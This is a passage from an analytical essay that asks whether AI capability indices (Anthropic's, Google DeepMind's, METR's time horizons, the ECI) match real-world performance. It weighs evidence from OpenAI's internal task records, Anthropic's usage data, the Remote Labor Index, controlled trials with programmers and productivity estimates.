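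METR saw Anthropic's computing data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Higher spending could still have contributed by paying for staff, data and experiments, and METR says it may have underestimated some factors, including non-AI ones in Anthropic's research.

The AECI may also exaggerate the speed-up because it focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, as do the measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's April study. But it could instead understate the speed-up. METR mentions evidence that AECI growth has at times understated the growth of AI's practical effects, and signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

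None of these explanations fully accounts for the acceleration in Anthropic's scores, although a slow starting period and some catching up could together make it much less than a doubling. I think the evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks is fairly strong, but the evidence that AI accounts for four fifths of the change is much weaker.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

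Google DeepMind looked for an acceleration in its own work and found no significant one. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, not to AI doing research. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview also scored above the company's trend line, and Anthropic's explanation did not involve AI either. A single high score can be the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump. Anthropic's case became clearer only when later models stayed above the old line.

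The two companies' reports don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic may have used AI more effectively in its research, or started from a slower pace. The two indices may also contain different tests, so an acceleration limited to a few kinds of task could be much easier to see on one index than on the other. Each company calculates its index privately, so nobody outside can put both sets of models on the same scale.

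Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This apparent reversal is consistent with steady growth in the index. If other sources of progress were becoming harder to exploit, AI could have contributed a growing share of the gains while the overall rate of progress stayed the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to later models than those in the October report.

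## Whether the index tracks real work

An index can rise steadily and agree well with its component benchmarks, yet still give the wrong idea of what AI can do in a job. Comparing benchmarks with one another can't reveal a fault they all share. If nearly every benchmark has clear instructions and answers that software can mark, a model that improves only at such tasks will improve on nearly every benchmark. Finding this fault requires evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as records of everyday or paid work.

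An index can be wrong about the level of capability or about how fast it grows. Suppose a model manages ten-hour tasks in tests but only one-hour tasks at work. If the ratio stays at ten, the growth rate is correct, and performance at work lags by 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at METR's doubling time of 4.3 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* relies on this reasoning when it says that its forecast of widespread software automation within a decade would hold even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten.

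An error in the growth rate matters more than a constant gap between tests and work, because the error compounds. If the horizon doubles every four months in tests but every eight months at work, a tenfold gap becomes an 80-fold gap after two years. A single comparison measures the gap at only one time, so testing the growth rate requires comparable work data from at least two dates.

### How benchmark tasks differ from work

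METR's 2025 paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes at length.

| METR's tasks | Many real tasks |
|---|---|
| Software marks the result | The result calls for a value judgement |
| The model works alone | The worker must coordinate or compete with others |
| Resources are rarely tight | Time, money or computing power is limited |
| One mistake seldom ruins the attempt | One mistake can be very costly |
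| Nothing changes unless the model changes it | Circumstances change during the work |

One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, adds that the tasks are well defined and need little knowledge of an existing project. Lee notes that at work, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

These differences probably make the measured level too high. Automatic marking may also make growth look too fast, because developers can train models on any task that software can mark. The METR author says evaluators would have to make their gradable tasks more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real performance, which is hard.

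METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors meant to capture what makes real work difficult. Witkin points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. This low success rate is good evidence that the index's level depends on the choice of tasks. But it doesn't show that growth was slower on messy tasks, because that would require comparing the rates of improvement in the two halves.

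Witkin also worries about leaked solutions. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Newer models may have seen more of them in training, which would make the trend too steep. The effect seems small for most models, since METR found that using only private tasks would change their horizons by 5% to 10%.

Horizons also differ between fields. Gradient Updates' *Where's my ten minute AGI* observes that people still write emails, even though most take less than an hour. Its main explanation is that METR measured horizons on a narrow range of tasks, and nobody knows how far the results apply to other work.

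METR's November 2026 update shows how much an index can differ from real work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Models still did worse than people on the update's tasks that required judgement.

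### OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks

OpenAI can directly check how well AI agents perform at work, because its researchers give them real tasks every day. In *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed these tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October | Growth in the odds of success |
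|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

On the shorter tasks, the odds of success (successes per failure) rose from 0.30 (23/77) to 0.85 (46/54) over these seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. On the longer tasks, the odds doubled about every 3.8 months over the same period.

METR's formula converts these figures into a rough time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the two groups' midpoints are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October, the natural logarithm of the odds was −0.16 for the first group and −0.62 for the second, so doubling a task's length reduced it by 0.46. The 50% point was therefore 0.16/0.46, or 0.35, doublings below 2.8 hours, at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives 51 minutes for March.

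By this estimate, the 50% horizon at OpenAI grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the index implies 3.8-fold growth over seven months. Performance at work thus grew somewhat more slowly than the index suggests, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to mean much. Because the estimate uses only two groups of tasks, no data are left to test whether the formula fits.

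### How the success rates could mislead

OpenAI described its original method in an earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), which covered January to July. An AI agent classified the researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so a rise from a September figure to a November one may partly reflect that update.

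AI judges can be far too generous. The Center for AI Safety tested them on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. OpenAI's classifier may be more accurate, especially since the September analysis was limited to tasks whose outcome it could establish. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

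A classifier that passes some failures can understate growth as well as exaggerate it. If OpenAI's classifier had passed 10% of the failures in both months, the true success rates on the shorter tasks would be 14% and 40%, and the odds would have grown almost fourfold instead of the measured 2.9-fold. The measured growth would be too high if newer agents' mistakes were harder to spot. For example, if the classifier made no errors in March but passed 20% of failures in October, the true rate would have risen only from 23% to 33%.

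OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate could also affect the trend. Agents are much better at some kinds of work than at others. The figures below come from OpenAI and iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
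| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

In its September report, OpenAI said that agent use had grown notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. If those tasks also became more common within each length group, average success would rise even if the agents didn't improve. This shift is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because it would have to be very large. With success rates fixed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for writing serving code, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to 39% of the work to raise the average from 25% to 46%.

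The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. A researcher who trusts an agent more may give it a harder three-hour task than before, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by calculating October's success rate for each kind of work and weighting the results by March's mix of tasks. The breakdown it published covers only August 1 to October 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

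### Naam's case against the charts

In November 2026, Naam used OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly mislead people about real work. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's results are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

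Naam accepts that exponential growth soon closes even a large gap. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or less than two years at METR's recent pace, so the more serious claim is that the horizon at work is also growing much more slowly. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind both METR's trend and the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress.

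Part of the gap in level may come from how METR and OpenAI define task length. METR's times are for people new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI groups tasks by estimates of how long a person would need. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, timing METR's tasks the same way would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold. Naam puts this difference at no more than tenfold, which would leave at least a threefold gap.

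Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil. If 15% of tasks are ambiguous or unsolvable, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for such tasks and for faulty tools, so the horizon based on OpenAI's unadjusted data is below 16 minutes. The adjustment is fair to the opposing view, but it makes the result depend on a guess about how many tasks were impossible. Naam says the overall conclusions change little under other assumptions.

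The claim about growth is weaker, because four months is about one doubling on METR's trend and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to small errors. Extending the rough calculation above to 80% success gives a horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. That is only 1.3-fold growth, compared with 2.6-fold for the 50% horizon. But if October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have grown 2.2-fold, to 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

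The lower success rate on long tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, which lengthens the 80% horizon. The 80% point lies far below the two-to-four-hour group, so a small change in slope moves it a long way. Naam's estimate uses more of OpenAI's data than these two groups, so it should be less fragile, but any 80% horizon depends heavily on how well the curve describes short tasks.

If the slow growth is real, agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. METR's 50% trend could still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to when it becomes practical to delegate work without checking it.

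### What Anthropic's users do

Anthropic's usage data from November 2025 show a much smaller gap. The company analysed a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million transcripts from its API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. It used Claude to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the attempt had succeeded.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, success on API requests fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours, crossing 50% at about 3.5 hours. The data predate Claude Opus 4.5. The longest 50% horizon METR had measured by then was 2.7 hours, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the real-world estimate was no shorter than METR's.

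On Claude.ai the estimated 50% point was about 19 hours. Anthropic thinks success fell more slowly there because people could correct the model during a conversation. This figure therefore measures a person and a model working together, while METR's measures a model working alone. Users also choose their tasks and may not request a 20-hour project if they expect Claude to fail at it, so the long tasks in the data are probably easier for AI than a random sample of long tasks.

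The API data also show why an 80% horizon can be misleading. If the typical task took 30 minutes in the under-an-hour group and eight hours in the over-five-hours group, METR's formula would put the 80% horizon at about 20 seconds, because success fell so little between those lengths. Many of the failures must therefore have causes other than length, such as vague requests or missing information. An 80% horizon based on everyday work measures how common those problems are as well as how long a task the model can handle.

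These data cover a single month, so they do not show how fast the horizon was growing.

### Freelance projects and a trial with programmers

The Remote Labor Index gives every model the same projects, so researchers' or customers' choices about what to delegate can't distort its trend. The 240 projects come from freelancers and cover fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their median completion time as 11.5 hours and their median price as $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

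The best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in less than eight months, according to The Decoder. The odds of success grew 7.5-fold, doubling in less than three months on average. Claude Fable 5 holds the record, although the judges had evaluated it on only 218 projects. Even if it had failed all the remaining projects, its score would be 14.6%, and the odds would still have grown more than sixfold.

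However, Fable 5's performance on freelance projects is low compared with METR's results. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released two months before Fable 5, had a 50% horizon of about 17 hours on METR's tasks, yet Fable 5 failed most of the freelance projects, half of which took people less than 11.5 hours. Many of these projects involve images and 3D models, which current AI handles much worse than code. These results are consistent with the index overstating how capable AI is in other fields, but not how fast it is improving there.

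Part of the increase may come from better tools, since the testers gave recent models a way to operate graphical programs directly. The projects are more realistic than most benchmarks, but they leave out direct contact with clients, so they are still simpler than a freelancer's job.

A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps people in their normal work, but its results can become less reliable as people come to depend on AI. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced programmers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later trial, described by METR (2026), returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new participants took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

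METR considers the later results unreliable, and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and programmers will probably hold back more of them as AI improves. A series of such trials could show little progress even if AI were improving rapidly.

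### Spending and productivity

Spending shows how much people value AI without requiring anyone to grade the work. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. However, researchers don't pay for this use, and the figure is based on OpenAI's list prices. EconoTimes reports that the figure can rise because people do more work, switch to more expensive models, or use agents that consume more computation per task. The increase therefore doesn't show that useful output grew by 62%.

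OpenAI also asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The choices were hypothetical, and the answers reflect the value of having agents rather than the improvement from one model to the next.

The effects are smaller and slower across a whole economy. Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Accounting for failed tasks reduced the estimate to 1.0–1.2 points, according to The Decoder. Allowing for essential parts of a job that AI can't speed up reduced it further, to 0.6–0.8 points.

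These are forecasts of what widespread adoption could do, not measurements. National productivity figures would be a late check on an AI index, because companies need time to adopt a new model and reorganise work around it. These figures also change with investment, the business cycle and the mix of industries, so a rise of half a point would not be enough to show that AI was the cause.

Productivity also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to capability. The METR author warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. If an agent goes from needing ten 6-minute interventions to needing five 12-minute ones, its user still spends an hour helping it.
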